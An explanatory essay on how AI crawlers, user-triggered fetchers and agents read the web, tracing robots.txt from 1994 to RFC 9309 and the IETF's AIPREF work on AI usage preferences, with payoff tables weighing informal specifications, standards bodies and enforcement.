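# Informal Specifications, Standards Bodies and Regulators: Who Sets the Rules for How AI Agents Read the Web

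## How automated systems read the web, and what a standard for them must settle

Much of a website's traffic comes from software. Search engines use programs to copy pages into an index, AI companies use them to collect text for their models, and chatbots open pages while a person waits for an answer. The publisher, meaning whoever runs the website and decides what to tell these programs, usually welcomes some of these visits but not others. No publisher can negotiate with every company that runs such a program, so both sides rely on shared conventions. The best known is robots.txt, a text file in use since 1994, which lists the parts of a site that particular programs should not visit.

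Robots.txt began as an informal specification, a published format that no standards body had approved. Some people think informal, openly licensed specifications can supply the rules for AI systems too. Others want the rules written by a standards body, an organisation with open procedures for agreeing technical standards. In practice that means the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, or the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes many of the web's. Still others think neither approach will have much effect until regulators make the rules binding. Judging between these views requires knowing what automated systems do with a page, because different systems use pages in different ways.

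### Four readers of one article

Suppose a regional newspaper publishes an article about the closure of a road bridge, with a repair schedule that its reporter got from the county.

A training crawler comes first. A crawler is a program that fetches pages in bulk. OpenAI says in its overview of its crawlers that one of them, GPTBot, collects pages that may be used in training. Training uses content to change a model's learned parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The article's influence spreads across those numbers, which makes it hard to remove. Google told the UK's competition regulator that it could not feasibly remove content already added to its search AI models, according to Rijo's *Explaining Google-Extended* (2026).

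A search crawler copies the same article to add it to a search index. OpenAI's search crawler, OAI-SearchBot, feeds an index that ChatGPT's search features use to choose which pages to show. Someone who searches for the bridge gets a link to the newspaper.

Then a driver asks a chatbot whether the bridge is open. A user-triggered fetcher, a program that fetches a page in response to a person's question to an AI system, retrieves the article, and the model answers from its text. This is called grounding, which means giving a model content to base its answer on at the time it answers, without changing its parameters. The driver gets the repair date and may never open the newspaper's site.

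The last reader is an agent, an AI system that reads pages and acts on them for a person, in several steps. A haulage firm might ask one to check the closure, plan a detour and book a ferry. Some agents run in the AI company's data centre, and others run inside the user's browser. *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (2025) points out that agents in the browser can reach the user's credentials, email and financial accounts. Such an agent could open the article through the user's paid subscription.

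*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) sorts AI bots into the same four classes, but calls the user-triggered fetcher an "AI assistant crawler". The names below come from that paper and from the documentation of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

| Company | Training | Search index | User-triggered fetcher | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPTBot | OAI-SearchBot | ChatGPT-User | ChatGPT Agent, Atlas |
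| Anthropic | ClaudeBot | Claude-SearchBot | Claude-User | Claude-Agent, Claude for Chrome |
| Google | Google-Extended (a name only) | Googlebot | Google-NotebookLM and others | Google-Agent |

Visits and uses don't match one to one, although the table makes them look as if they do. If a site allows both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI may serve both purposes from a single crawl. Google-Extended is a policy token, a name on the User-agent line of robots.txt that stands for a use rather than a crawler. Googlebot fetches the bridge article once, and the newspaper uses the token to tell Google whether it may use the copy to train its Gemini models and to ground answers in the Gemini apps. Since that grounding draws on Google's existing search index, the newspaper's server records nothing when it happens. The token has no effect on AI Overviews, the generated summaries that Google places in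 its search results. A publisher therefore cannot tell from its server logs what anyone did with the article.

This is why recent proposals try to regulate use as well as fetching, though use is awkward to define. The most developed attempt is *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), a September 2026 draft from the IETF's working group on AI preferences, AIPREF. It separates three categories. "AI training" covers changing the parameters of a generative model. "AI use" covers giving such a model content that the user did not directly provide, which includes most grounding. "Search" covers applications whose main purpose is to select content and send people to it, with a link to the original. Permission for search also covers training a model that serves only the search application, for instance to rank results, but it does not cover generating summaries.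 A site that allows search and refuses AI training can therefore still have its articles used to train a ranking model. Keller and Thomson mark these definitions as lacking consensus, and one open issue is whether a user who pastes an article's address into a chatbot, as the driver at the bridge might, has "directly" provided the article.

### Syntax, meaning, identity, consequence

Any standard for this traffic has to settle where the publisher writes the message, what it contains, who is reading it, and what happens if the reader ignores it. The message is a signal, a machine-readable statement of what the publisher wants, and does not block anything by itself.

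A standard must settle where publishers put the signal and how they write it. A publisher might put it in a file at the top of the site, in the headers that a server sends with each page, or inside the page, and software that looks in only one place will miss signals in the others. In the format that Keller and Thomson propose as an example, `train-ai=n` refuses training, but the capital letters in `Train-AI=n` make the line unreadable. The software must then treat the publisher's preference as unknown, as if the publisher had written nothing.

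Even a well-formed line can be ambiguous. In robots.txt, `Disallow: /` under a crawler's name asks that crawler to fetch nothing from the site. OpenAI reads this line under GPTBot as a statement that the site's content should not go into training, while Anthropic reads it under ClaudeBot as covering the site's future material. It isn't obvious that either reading covers a copy of the bridge article that another website reprinted or that a crawler collected last year. The absence of a stated preference also needs a meaning, but Keller and Thomson deliberately don't define one, so an operator, the company that runs the reading program, may assume whatever default it likes.

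The companies also disagree about whether robots.txt applies to a fetch that a person has requested. Google's user-triggered fetchers generally ignore it. OpenAI tells publishers that robots.txt rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User. Its documentation had said that they did, until OpenAI removed that wording on 9 December 2025, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*. Anthropic honours robots.txt for all three of its robots, including Claude-User. The argument for exempting these fetchers is that a program opening one page at a person's request resembles a browser, and nobody expects a browser to consult robots.txt. The argument against is that the publisher loses the visit either way, and a million such requests can load a server as heavily as a crawl.

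Publishers can easily check a program's identity only if its operator cooperates. Each request for a page normally carries a user-agent header, a line of text naming the program, but anyone can type "Googlebot" there. Google therefore lets publishers also check the network address a request comes from and the hostname registered for that address. These checks don't work for an agent inside a user's browser, because it often has the same user-agent header as an ordinary copy of Chrome and its requests come from the user's own home connection.

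Wang and colleagues tested how well websites can tell AI agents from people. They built a test website with a flight-booking form, a shop and a forum, ran seven agents through it about a thousand times each, and had 56 students do the same tasks. The bot detection of Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, caught one of the seven agents. A classifier that the researchers trained on browser details, typing, scrolling and mouse movement caught all seven. Some agents paste text where a person would type it, or jump to a button without moving the mouse towards it. This result is encouraging for publishers but probably won't last, because the researchers expect that later agents may behave more like people, and a developer could deliberately remove several of these quirks. Operators can instead sign their requests cryptographically, which works for those who want publishers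 to recognise them.

An AI company can tell which server a line in robots.txt came from, but not whose wishes it expresses. A photographer, for example, may want something different from the newspaper that publishes the picture.

Consequence concerns what happens when a reader finds and understands a signal but ignores it. Enforcement here means anything that penalizes or prevents ignoring a signal, such as blocking, a contract or a fine. Keller and Thomson say their vocabulary provides none: "Preferences are not a security mechanism." They could hardly have added it, because the working group's charter, in the copy at *AI Preferences (aipref) Internet Drafts*, rules out both technical enforcement and protocols for authenticating crawlers. If the IETF finishes this work, it will have settled syntax and meaning, but identity and consequence will have to be settled elsewhere.

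### Who can make a rule, and who has to agree

An individual can write a specification in a weekend and publish it on a website without anyone's agreement. Its authority depends only on how many people use it. A specification from a group of companies carries more weight because its members control the software that would have to comply. On 30 October 2026 Anthropic began to recognise a signal that websites can use to refuse AI training, and OpenAI has said it plans to support it, according to Search Engine World (2026). Anthropic says the signal follows a draft based on IETF work and warns that its own interpretation of the signal may change. No standards body has approved the signal, so it remains an informal specification despite the size of the companies behind it.

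An industry foundation, such as the Linux Foundation, is a nonprofit that companies fund to look after shared software and specifications. It takes control of a format away from any single company, usually under rules the funding companies have agreed on. Unlike all of these bodies, a regulator can impose penalties, but only within its own jurisdiction, and it commonly leaves the file format to others.

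The IETF has no members. Anyone may join a mailing list or meeting and contribute as an individual, according to the IETF AIPREF Working Group's *An Unofficial Guide to Participating in the IETF*. IETF documents come in different grades, which outsiders often confuse.

An Internet-Draft is a working document that anyone may submit without others' agreement. It expires after six months unless someone replaces or advances it. In *The Internet Standards Process*, a proposed revision of the IETF's rules, Salz and Bradner (2026) write that Internet-Drafts "have no formal status". When a company announces that it has "submitted a standard to the IETF", this may mean only that an employee uploaded an Internet-Draft.

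A working-group draft is one the group has adopted, which means its chairs asked the mailing list whether the document was a reasonable place to start and judged that it was. The file name then changes from one that includes a person's name, such as `draft-nottingham-httpbis-another-header`, to one that begins `draft-ietf-`. Adoption does not imply agreement on the contents. Keller and Thomson's adopted draft opens with a notice that nothing in it reflects the group's consensus.

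An RFC (Request for Comments) is a numbered document in a permanent series. Before a working-group draft can become one, the chairs must find rough consensus in the group, an area director must review the text, the whole IETF must have a chance to object, and the Internet Engineering Steering Group, made up of the area directors and the IETF's chair, must approve it. Working groups do not vote. Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, explains that they hum for or against a proposal to avoid majority rule, and chairs may overrule an objector once the group has heard out the argument. This process takes time. The IETF's *Process Document Consolidation (procon)* shows that Salz and Bradner's revision was at version 03 in January 2026 and at version 11 in July, when it had reached last call in its working group.

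Only some RFCs are standards. Others have the status "Informational" or "Experimental", and some come from outside the IETF's consensus process. The IETF's *About RFCs* lists five publication streams, and only the IETF's own can produce standards. Even a full standard is voluntary for developers and network operators.

W3C is a membership organisation, and the gap between its lightest and heaviest documents is wider. Anyone can join a Community Group without paying, and only the group has to agree to its reports. These reports are not W3C standards, although readers may mistake them for standards because they carry the W3C name. W3C's standards are called Recommendations. A chartered Working Group drafts each one, and the group and W3C's staff must both approve its move to "Candidate Recommendation". Under W3C's process rules, the group must also show that implementations exist and work together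 (W3C, 2020). The Advisory Committee, which has a representative from each member organisation, then reviews the text. The sequence included another stage until August 2025, when W3C removed it but kept the conditions (W3C, 2025).

### Coordination or conflict

How much of this machinery the web needs depends on the kind of problem the publisher and the operator have. Two payoff tables with invented numbers show the difference. In each cell, the first number is the publisher's gain and the second is the operator's.

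In the first table, both sides want the message to get through. The publisher can write it in format A or format B, and the operator can build software for either.

| | Operator reads A | Operator reads B |
|---|---|---|
| **Publisher writes A** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Publisher writes B** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Game theorists call this pure coordination. Once both sides use A, neither can gain by switching alone, and the same holds for B. Anything that makes one format the obvious choice can solve the problem, such as a clear document or one large early adopter. Penalties are unnecessary because nobody wants to deviate. An individual author can therefore solve a problem like this. A standards body becomes useful when the formats favour different sides, for example when the payoffs are 3, 1 if both use A and 1, 3 if both use B. Both sides would still rather agree than not, but they prefer different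 formats and need a neutral place to negotiate.

In the second table, the publisher has asked the operator not to train on the bridge article, and the operator fully understands the request. The publisher can leave the article open to everyone or put it behind a login, which also drives away some human readers.

| | Operator honours the request | Operator ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| **Article open** | 3, 2 | 0, 3 |
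| **Article behind a login** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

The operator gains 1 by ignoring the request, whatever the publisher does. It gets 3 instead of 2 if the article is open, and 1 instead of 0 if the article is behind a login, where a few copies still leak out. The publisher can foresee this and chooses the login, so each gets 1. If the article were open and the operator honoured the request, the publisher would get 3 and the operator 2, but a clearer format doesn't change the payoffs that lead them away from that outcome.

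Enforcement can make honouring a publisher's request the better choice for an operator. If ignoring the request gains the operator 1, and the publisher detects a breach with probability *p* and the operator then pays a penalty *F*, honouring it is better once *p* × *F* exceeds 1. The penalty must therefore exceed 2 if half of all breaches are detected, and 10 if only one in ten is. Better identification of agents can partly substitute for larger penalties. Agents that pass for people are harder to detect, so a rule needs a larger penalty to work on them.

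Blocking is the publisher's own form of enforcement, and it also has a drawback that the table leaves out. Rijo cites a study by Hangcheng Zhao and Ron Berman in which news publishers that blocked AI crawlers lost about 7% of their weekly visits within six weeks. A licence is sometimes better than blocking or an honoured refusal. If training on the article were worth 7 to the operator instead of 3, any fee between 3 and 5 would leave both sides better off than an honoured refusal. But an operator that can take the article for free has little reason to pay, so licensing also depends on some means of enforcement.

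Much of the disagreement over who should set the rules is about which table applies. People who think the first one fits will see no need for a regulator, while those who think the second one fits will expect even a well-written voluntary file to fail. The numbers in the tables can also change. An operator that fears lawsuits or a bad reputation may gain nothing by ignoring a request, which makes the second problem close to the first. Which table describes the web today is an open question, and the answer may differ between training and search, where the newspaper mostly wants readers to find it.

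## The case for informal specifications: robots.txt from 1994 to today

People who favour informal specifications mostly see the web's difficulty as one of coordination. They believe that if somebody writes down a short, free format for a problem people already have, developers will adopt it without asking anyone's permission. In their view, a rule is a standard if programs follow it, whether or not a committee has approved it.

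Robots.txt is the best example for advocates of informal specifications. Most web robots supported it within months of the first proposal, but the IETF did not publish it as an RFC for another 28 years. According to Search Engine World, people who optimise sites for search engines had a running joke that it was the "Not-really-a-standard Standard". They did not notice its approval for three years, which suggests that approval changed little in their daily work.

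An IETF motto comes close to this view. According to Resnick, Dave Clark told a 1992 meeting that the IETF rejects "kings, presidents and voting" and believes in "rough consensus and running code". "Running code" means that working products count for more than designs on paper. Advocates of informal specifications rely on this half of the motto more than on "rough consensus".

The IETF's RFC 5218, a 2008 study of why protocols succeed, lists success factors that include meeting a real need, deployment in small steps, open code, freedom from usage restrictions and an openly available specification. Robots.txt did well on all of these in 1994. For most of its life, though, it did badly on another factor in the list, an open process for maintaining the protocol.

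### An agreement among robot authors

In 1993, web crawlers, then called robots, started visiting places where server owners didn't want them. *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (The Web Robots Pages, 1994), the original specification, lists the complaints. Some robots swamped servers with rapid requests or fetched the same files repeatedly. Others crawled very deep trees of pages or triggered scripts with side effects, such as casting votes.

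On 25 February 1994, Martijn Koster, then at the British software company Nexor, emailed a proposed remedy to a mailing list of web developers. Koster's message, *Important* (1994), pointed out that the proposal required no changes to servers, browsers or protocols. Koster saw no fundamental problems because "the major robot writers are in favour of this idea".

By 30 June, members of a separate mailing list for robot authors had reached a consensus. The specification describes it as an agreement between most robot authors and other interested people, and says it is "not an official standard backed by a standards body", is not owned by any company, and is "not enforced by anybody". Three days later, Koster (1994), in *ANNOUNCE*, told the web developers' list that for most robots in operation, support for the method was either already in place or promised for the near future.

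Koster (1996), in *Evaluation of the Standard for Robots Exclusion*, attributed this success to simplicity. An administrator could write the file in a text editor, a programmer could parse it easily, and nobody had to install anything. That is plausible, but the agreement also had an unusual advantage. The people who wrote the rule were largely those whose programs would have to follow it, and they were few enough to settle the matter on one mailing list.

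### Twenty-five years of drift

Koster did not think informality was enough, and the 1996 evaluation ends by recommending that any future version be either an RFC or a standard backed by W3C. That November, Koster posted a stricter text, *RFC, draft 1* (1996), to the robots list and called it "more what I should have written in 1994". It became an Internet-Draft in December, titled *A Method for Web Robots Control* (1996). The draft expired on 4 June 1997, and no RFC followed until 2022.

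By 2001 Koster had changed position. eWeek's *No Bots Allowed!* (2001) reports that Koster did not intend to take robots.txt to a standards group. A federal judge had recently relied partly on eBay's robots.txt in ordering another company to stop crawling eBay's auctions, and Koster thought an informal convention might carry less weight in court. Koster said that might not be so bad for people who wanted an open web. Unlike the argument about adoption, this argument for informality treats a weak rule as desirable, because a strong one would let publishers keep robots away from public pages.

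Meanwhile, people kept asking for more features. The 1996 evaluation discusses requests for a delay between visits, preferred visiting hours, wildcards in paths, and a way to let robots visit a page without indexing it. Koster resisted most of these to keep the file simple. In February 1997, Giudici and Sappia proposed their own extension in another Internet-Draft, *An Extension to the Web Robots Control Method for supporting Mobile Agents*.

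Search engines eventually added some of these features without a common specification. According to *Explaining robots.txt* (Rijo, 2026), Bing has documented support since 2009 for `Crawl-delay`, a line that asks a crawler to pause between requests, but Google ignores it. A publisher with a struggling server could write the line correctly and slow only Bing's crawler. Google did follow `noindex`, a line that asked search engines to leave a page out of their results, for years, but announced in July 2019 that it would stop on 1 September. Google had found that other rules contradicted its unofficial ones in all but 0.001% of files.

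This episode weakens the claim that adoption works as a vote. Google's choice counts for far more than a small publisher's, and Google could give two months' notice and withdraw a rule from everybody who relied on it. Standards bodies also have powerful participants, but those participants at least have to respond to objections.

Google made that announcement a day after it had asked for a proper standard. Google's *Formalizing the Robots Exclusion Protocol Specification* (2019) says that developers had interpreted the file differently over the years, and that the ambiguity made it hard for website owners to write rules correctly. About half a billion websites were using robots.txt by then. Gary Illyes of Google sent the draft to the IETF's HTTP group and, in *Draft submission* (2019), asked members to confirm that it matched current practice. Nottingham, in *Re: Draft submission*, suggested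 taking it to the group that finds the right place for new proposals, since having a definitive place would help ensure that the text reflected a wider consensus.

The robots.txt draft never got a working group, so an area director sponsored it instead. The IESG's approval notice, or *Protocol Action*, records "some expression of dismay" about that route. Koster and three Google employees wrote the final text. The IETF reviewed it and made important changes, but robots.txt became a standard mainly because a large operator decided to write down what crawlers already did.

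### One file, line by line

The final text is RFC 9309, by Koster, Illyes and colleagues (2022), in *Robots Exclusion Protocol*. Suppose that the regional newspaper with the article about the bridge closure puts this file at the top level of its site, under the name `/robots.txt`:

```
User-agent: *
Crawl-delay: 10
Disallow: /archive/
Allow: /archive/bridge/
Disallow: /archive/bridge/drafts/

User-agent: GPTBot
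User-agent: ClaudeBot
Disallow: /
```

The file has two groups. A group is one or more `User-agent` lines followed by the rules for the crawlers they name. It ends at the next group's `User-agent` line or at the end of the file. In the 1994 format, a blank line also ended a group, so a stray one could cut off the group's later rules. In RFC 9309, blank lines have no effect.

A crawler first looks for its own name, ignoring capitals, so `gptbot` would work as well as `GPTBot`. If several groups name the same crawler, it combines their rules. GPTBot and ClaudeBot find their names in the second group, where `Disallow: /` covers every path on the site. Googlebot finds no group of its own, so it uses the first group, whose asterisk stands for every crawler that the file doesn't name. Without that group, no rules would apply to Googlebot.

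A crawler with its own group ignores the asterisk group. Suppose the newspaper moves GPTBot to a separate group and writes only `Disallow: /archive/bridge/drafts/` there. GPTBot may now fetch the rest of the archive, which is still closed to unnamed crawlers. To prevent this, the newspaper has to repeat the general rules in GPTBot's group. Koster considered a scheme for inheriting rules in 1996 but rejected it as too complicated, partly because few sites then wrote separate rules for particular robots. Publishers who want to admit search engines but refuse AI training now have to write such rules.

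The `Crawl-delay` line isn't part of RFC 9309. A crawler may interpret such extra lines, but they must not affect how it reads the rules around them. Googlebot ignores this line and still processes the three path rules.

Each path rule covers any address that begins with its path. Matching is case-sensitive, so `/Archive/` is a different path. When several rules match, the longest one applies. RFC 9309 measures length in bytes, which for plain English paths is the same as counting characters. The 1996 Internet-Draft instead used the first matching rule in the file. The table applies both methods to three pages that Googlebot might request.

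| Requested path | Matching rules, with their lengths | RFC 9309: longest match | 1996 draft: first match |
|---|---|---|---|
| `/archive/2019/fair.html` | Disallow (9) | Refused | Refused |
| `/archive/bridge/closure.html` | Disallow (9), Allow (16) | Allowed | Refused |
| `/archive/bridge/drafts/schedule.html` | Disallow (9), Allow (16), Disallow (23) | Refused | Refused |

A crawler that followed the 1996 draft would miss the article about the closure, which is the one the newspaper most wants people to find. A crawler built strictly to the 1994 specification would miss it too, because that version has no `Allow` line. If the newspaper moved the `Allow` line to the top, a first-match crawler would fetch the drafts as well. Ordering the rules from longest to shortest gives the same answers under both methods, but an administrator would have to know that both methods existed. Under RFC 9309,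 a crawler should follow `Allow` when an `Allow` and a `Disallow` rule are equally specific.

### What 28 years settled

In RFC 9309, an asterisk stands for any run of characters and a dollar sign marks the end of a path. If the server returns an error in the 500 range when a crawler requests robots.txt, the crawler must assume that the whole site is off limits, although after a long period, such as 30 days, it may act as if the file did not exist. The crawler should follow at least five redirects to find the file, should not normally use a stored copy for more than 24 hours, and must read at least the first 500 kibibytes, about half a million characters.

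One of these decisions reversed Koster's earlier advice. Under the 1996 draft, a robot should treat the entire site as closed if the server refused its request for robots.txt with a 401 or 403 code. Under RFC 9309, a crawler that receives any code from 400 to 499 may fetch anything on the site, as if the file were missing. A publisher who blocks access to robots.txt in the hope of keeping crawlers out therefore gives them permission to crawl the whole site. The choice is debatable, but it at least gives crawler developers a common rule.

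The RFC uses "MUST" many times, which makes it look stricter than it is. These requirements define a conforming crawler, but no one has to build one. Roman Danyliw, an area director who reviewed the text, raised this point in the IESG's ballot, *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (2022). The draft described rules that crawlers "are expected to obey". Danyliw thought this too strong because "there is no enforcement mechanism", and the published version says that crawlers "are requested to honor" the rules.

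It then adds that "these rules are not a form of access authorization." A publisher who needs to control access should use something like a password. Anyone can open the newspaper's file, for example, and learn that the site has a directory called `/archive/bridge/drafts/`, even if no public page links to it. A rival could then look inside that directory.

The RFC also doesn't cover what an operator may do with a page after fetching it. `Disallow` applies only to access, so the standard has no line that means "index this, but don't train on it".

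### What an open licence secures

Advocates usually want informal specifications to be openly licensed as well. Copyright covers a specification's wording but generally not the method it describes, so a programmer can write a robots.txt parser without a licence to copy the document. A copyright licence matters to someone who wants to reprint the text, translate it, or publish a changed version when the original maintainers lose interest.

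Patents are a different risk, since a patent can cover the method itself. A patent holder could publish a specification for free copying and then demand royalties from everyone who implements it. Creative Commons licences, which many authors use for documents, don't license patents. Implementers need a separate promise that covers patents, and it binds only the people or companies that make it, so anyone else with a relevant patent can still sue.

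The formats in this debate differ widely on both counts. Microformats are conventions for labelling things such as people and events in a web page's code. Schema.org is a larger vocabulary for the same purpose, sponsored by Google, Microsoft and other search companies. Llms.txt, proposed in 2024, is a file that points language models to a site's most useful pages.

| Specification | Copyright in the text | Patents |
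|---|---|---|
| Robots.txt, 1994 | No licence notice | No promise |
| Microformats, recent specifications | Editors waive copyright (CC0) | Editors promise not to assert their own patents (Open Web Foundation Agreement) |
| Schema.org | Anyone may copy and change it, with credit and under the same licence (CC BY-SA 3.0) | Sponsors offer a royalty-free licence for putting the markup in web pages |
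| Llms.txt | Anyone may copy and change it if they keep the notices (Apache 2.0) | Contributors license patents that their own contributions would infringe |
| IETF standards | Anyone may copy and translate them; changed versions only within the IETF's process, except for code | Participants must disclose relevant patents they know of, but need not license them free |
| W3C Recommendations | Anyone may copy them; the right to change them depends on the licence W3C used | Working Group participants commit to royalty-free licences, unless they exclude a patent early on |

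As worded, Schema.org's patent offer covers publishers who write the markup but not programs that read it, such as AI agents. The Apache licence was designed for software, so it is less clear how far its patent grant protects someone who writes a separate program from the llms.txt description. W3C gives implementers the strongest patent protection of the six. An informal specification can have the most permissive terms for its text and still offer less protection against the companies most likely to own patents, because those companies never had to join a standards body and accept its patent terms.

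The only dispute over terms in the history of robots.txt concerned copyright. The version that Koster, Illyes and colleagues (2021) submitted barred anyone from modifying the document or creating derivative works, except to format it as an RFC or translate it. This clause would have stopped later IETF participants from revising the standard without the authors' consent. Participants "objected strongly", according to the IESG, and the authors removed the clause. The standards body thus made the specification more open than its authors had intended. No one had filed a patent disclosure against the draft, according to the IETF's *Shepherd writeup*.

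Robots.txt is weak evidence that open licensing matters. The Web Robots Pages' *The Web Robots FAQ* places its answers in the public domain, but the 1994 specification has no such statement, and developers adopted it anyway. The format was so small that they had little to copy and, it seems, little reason to worry about licensing.

### Readers that send no visitors back

Early robots.txt files often helped crawler operators. One example in the 1994 specification closes a directory with the comment "This is an infinite virtual URL space", and another closes temporary files that "will soon disappear". A search engine gains nothing by indexing either. Publishers and operators wanted the same outcome from rules like these, so they only needed a clear format.

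Search engines also had reasons to respect less convenient requests. Site owners mostly welcomed search engines because, according to a 1990s O'Reilly handbook, being listed helped them attract customers. Ted Hardie, who guided RFC 9309 through the IETF's review, described this shared interest in a paper for a 2024 workshop on controlling AI crawlers. *Crawlers, adversaries, and exclusions* (Hardie, 2024) explains that site owners wanted traffic and search engines wanted content, so each benefited from the other's success. Publishers could also block a misbehaving crawler's network addresses, feed it garbage, or in some cases turn to a regulator.

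Repeated visits make those remedies effective. In the earlier payoff table for the bridge article, an operator gets 2 by honouring a refusal and 3 by ignoring it, but only 1 once the newspaper has put its articles behind a login. An operator that ignores the refusal gains 1 today and loses 1 on every later visit. If it values each visit at a fraction *d* of the one before, the later losses add up to *d* + *d*² + *d*³ + …, or *d* / (1 − *d*). Honouring the refusal is worthwhile once *d* reaches one half. If the newspaper notices a breach only with probability *p*, the threshold rises to 1 / (1 + *p*), or about 0.91 when it notices one breach in ten.

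A search engine has to return constantly to keep its index fresh, and a publisher can see from the results whether it has copied a forbidden page, so its *d* and *p* are both high. A training crawler may need an article only once. The publisher will also struggle to prove a breach because, as Hardie points out, the operator could have found the same text on another site that had not refused crawling. Companies do return for new material when they train new models, so there is still some pressure to comply, but it is much weaker.

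Grounding is a mixed case. A chatbot that answers questions about road closures needs the newspaper's latest page every day, so losing access would hurt it. But it may send few readers to the newspaper, so the newspaper has less to lose by blocking it. With an agent in a user's browser, *d* may be high while *p* is close to zero, since the newspaper can't easily detect the agent.

Hardie concludes that search engines used to contend with publishers who wanted more attention than their pages deserved, but publishers now contend with AI developers who want content and bring no attention to its source. Hardie still thinks a standard way to refuse AI training in robots.txt would be a sensible next step, partly because it would give publishers evidence for a legal complaint. But it would be limited, because robots.txt sorts permissions by directory. NASA's site, for example, mixes material anyone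 may use with pictures that belong to other people, and directory rules can't easily separate them.

### The defenders' reply

Illyes defended robots.txt at the same workshop, in *The case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol*, arguing that the file suits AI training and grounding as well as search because publishers already know it and new crawlers can read it with free software. Google's records show more than four billion hosts with a robots.txt file. Illyes says that the vast majority of current crawler operators honour these files, and that firewalls will always be available for the other crawlers. Illyes accepts that robots.txt is an honour system, but says the same is true of every other scheme that puts instructions in a file.

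The point about honour systems is a good one, and it narrows Hardie's objection. If AI companies have no reason to respect a voluntary signal, that will be true whether Koster, the IETF or W3C wrote it. The loss of traffic is an argument for enforcement, but it has little bearing on who should write the format.

The four billion hosts show only that publishers find robots.txt worth writing, or that their software writes it for them. Publishers did turn to it when AI crawlers arrived. According to Rijo, 35.7% of the world's 1,000 largest websites blocked GPTBot by August 2024, up from 5% when it launched a year earlier. But it is the crawler operators who have to comply, and counting files can't show whether they do. In *Obituary*, a mock death notice for robots.txt, Fries (2025) blames its end on "systematic disregard by AI corporations". That is too sweeping, given that OpenAI and Anthropic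 both say they respect it for their training crawlers.

Illyes also argues that operators can extend the format as they always have, for instance with a `disallow-ai` line or a `GENAI` category on the `User-agent` line. The history of `Allow`, which Koster added in 1996, suggests a difficulty. A robot that didn't understand `Allow` fetched fewer pages than it could have, which Koster considered safe, but a crawler that doesn't understand `disallow-ai` will skip the line and fetch pages that the publisher meant to refuse. The line has no effect on a crawler until its operator chooses to support it, and an operator that wants the content has little reason to do so quickly.

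Firewalls work best against crawlers that serve a single purpose and identify themselves accurately. A publisher can block GPTBot and stay in Google's search results, but it can't use a firewall to keep its articles out of AI Overviews without also blocking Google's search crawler.

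## The case for a standards body: the IETF's work on AI preferences

A newspaper has no standard way to say in robots.txt that it wants to appear in Google's search results but not in the AI summaries above them. People who favour a standards body think the web needs a standard line about how content may be used, and that it will work only if publishers, search engines and AI companies have debated and settled its meaning in public. The IETF has been trying to write one since January 2025, when it chartered its AI Preferences working group (AIPREF).

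Mark Nottingham and Suresh Krishnan chair the group and described its work in *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025). Paul Keller of Open Future, a European think tank, edits the vocabulary with Martin Thomson of Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. Thomson also edits a companion document with Gary Illyes of Google, who had earlier argued that operators could extend robots.txt by themselves.

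### One meaning behind many formats

*Divergent Mechanisms, Elusive Vocabularies* (Keller, 2026) gives the fullest version of the argument, dividing the problem into layers. A vocabulary defines kinds of use, an attachment mechanism ties a statement to a piece of content, and enforcement depends on the applicable law. Competing attachment mechanisms do little harm, since a photographer may need a statement inside an image file while a newspaper needs one that covers a whole site. Problems arise when each format also defines words like "training" and "search" differently.

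Keller's survey covers five formats from outside the IETF that let publishers refuse some uses of their content. If 20 operators read all five, each has to decide for itself whether "AI input" in one format means the same as "AI use" in another. That makes 100 private interpretations, which publishers can't inspect. With a shared vocabulary, the maintainers of each format would publish one translation, five in total. Keller and Thomson's draft requires anyone who designs an alternative format to define how it maps to the vocabulary and back.

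If the maintainers don't use the IETF's vocabulary, it becomes a sixth set of definitions and the saving disappears. This has already started to happen. The group behind Really Simple Licensing, a format for licensing content to AI companies, took its first list of uses from AIPREF's draft in July 2025, then switched in September to the terms of Content Signals, a format from Cloudflare. Cloudflare has waived its copyright in Content Signals, so anyone may copy or change the text, but Keller still calls the format "vendor-controlled" because Cloudflare alone decides what the official version contains. A dissatisfied publisher can start a rival format but has no say in the one that crawlers read.

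### What open procedures add

Nottingham has written two RFCs that bear on whether a standards body deserves more trust than a company. RFC 9518, *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards* (2023), borrows terms for three kinds of legitimacy from political science. Input legitimacy comes from who can take part, throughput legitimacy from a visible procedure with appeals, and output legitimacy from results that work. Nottingham credits the IETF with some of each, since anyone may join as an individual, objectors can appeal, and the internet runs on its past standards. A company's file can gain output legitimacy by working well, but a publisher who dislikes Cloudflare's definition of search has no meeting to attend and nobody to appeal to.

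Nottingham wrote the other document, RFC 8890, *The Internet is for End Users* (2020), for the Internet Architecture Board, which advises the IETF on long-term questions. The Board wants the IETF to favour end users, the people whose activities a standard ultimately supports, when their interests conflict with those of other parties. In the bridge closure example, the end user is the driver asking whether the road is open. The driver's interests come before those of the newspaper and the AI company. The newspaper can still argue that its preferred outcome serves the driver because somebody has to pay for the reporting, and the AI company can argue the same for its own since the driver wants an answer now.

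RFC 8890 does not claim that the IETF has any special insight into what is good for users, and expects it to consult people outside the organisation. In RFC 9518, Nottingham concludes that standards bodies can do little to prevent centralisation, partly because nobody has to adopt a standard, and sees more promise in law. Nottingham also concedes that the cost of taking part favours large companies. Neither document is an IETF standard. The first gives the Board's opinion, and the second is an independent submission without IETF consensus. They support the modest claim that losers are more likely to accept a rule if it comes from an open procedure. They give little reason to expect a company to follow such a rule when it has enough to gain from ignoring it.

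### The charter and its gaps

The IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* charter asks for a vocabulary, ways to attach preferences to content, and a standard method of reconciling several preferences about the same content. It expects the group to work with other bodies on formats they control, such as W3C on web pages and the International Press Telecommunications Council on photographs. It excludes enforcement, the authentication of crawlers, registries of preferences, and auditing or other transparency measures for AI training.

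The exclusion of auditing matters because a preference about use is harder to check than the old rule about access. The newspaper can find a forbidden fetch in its server logs, but the logs don't show how the fetched page was used, and AIPREF isn't allowed to write the tools for checking that.

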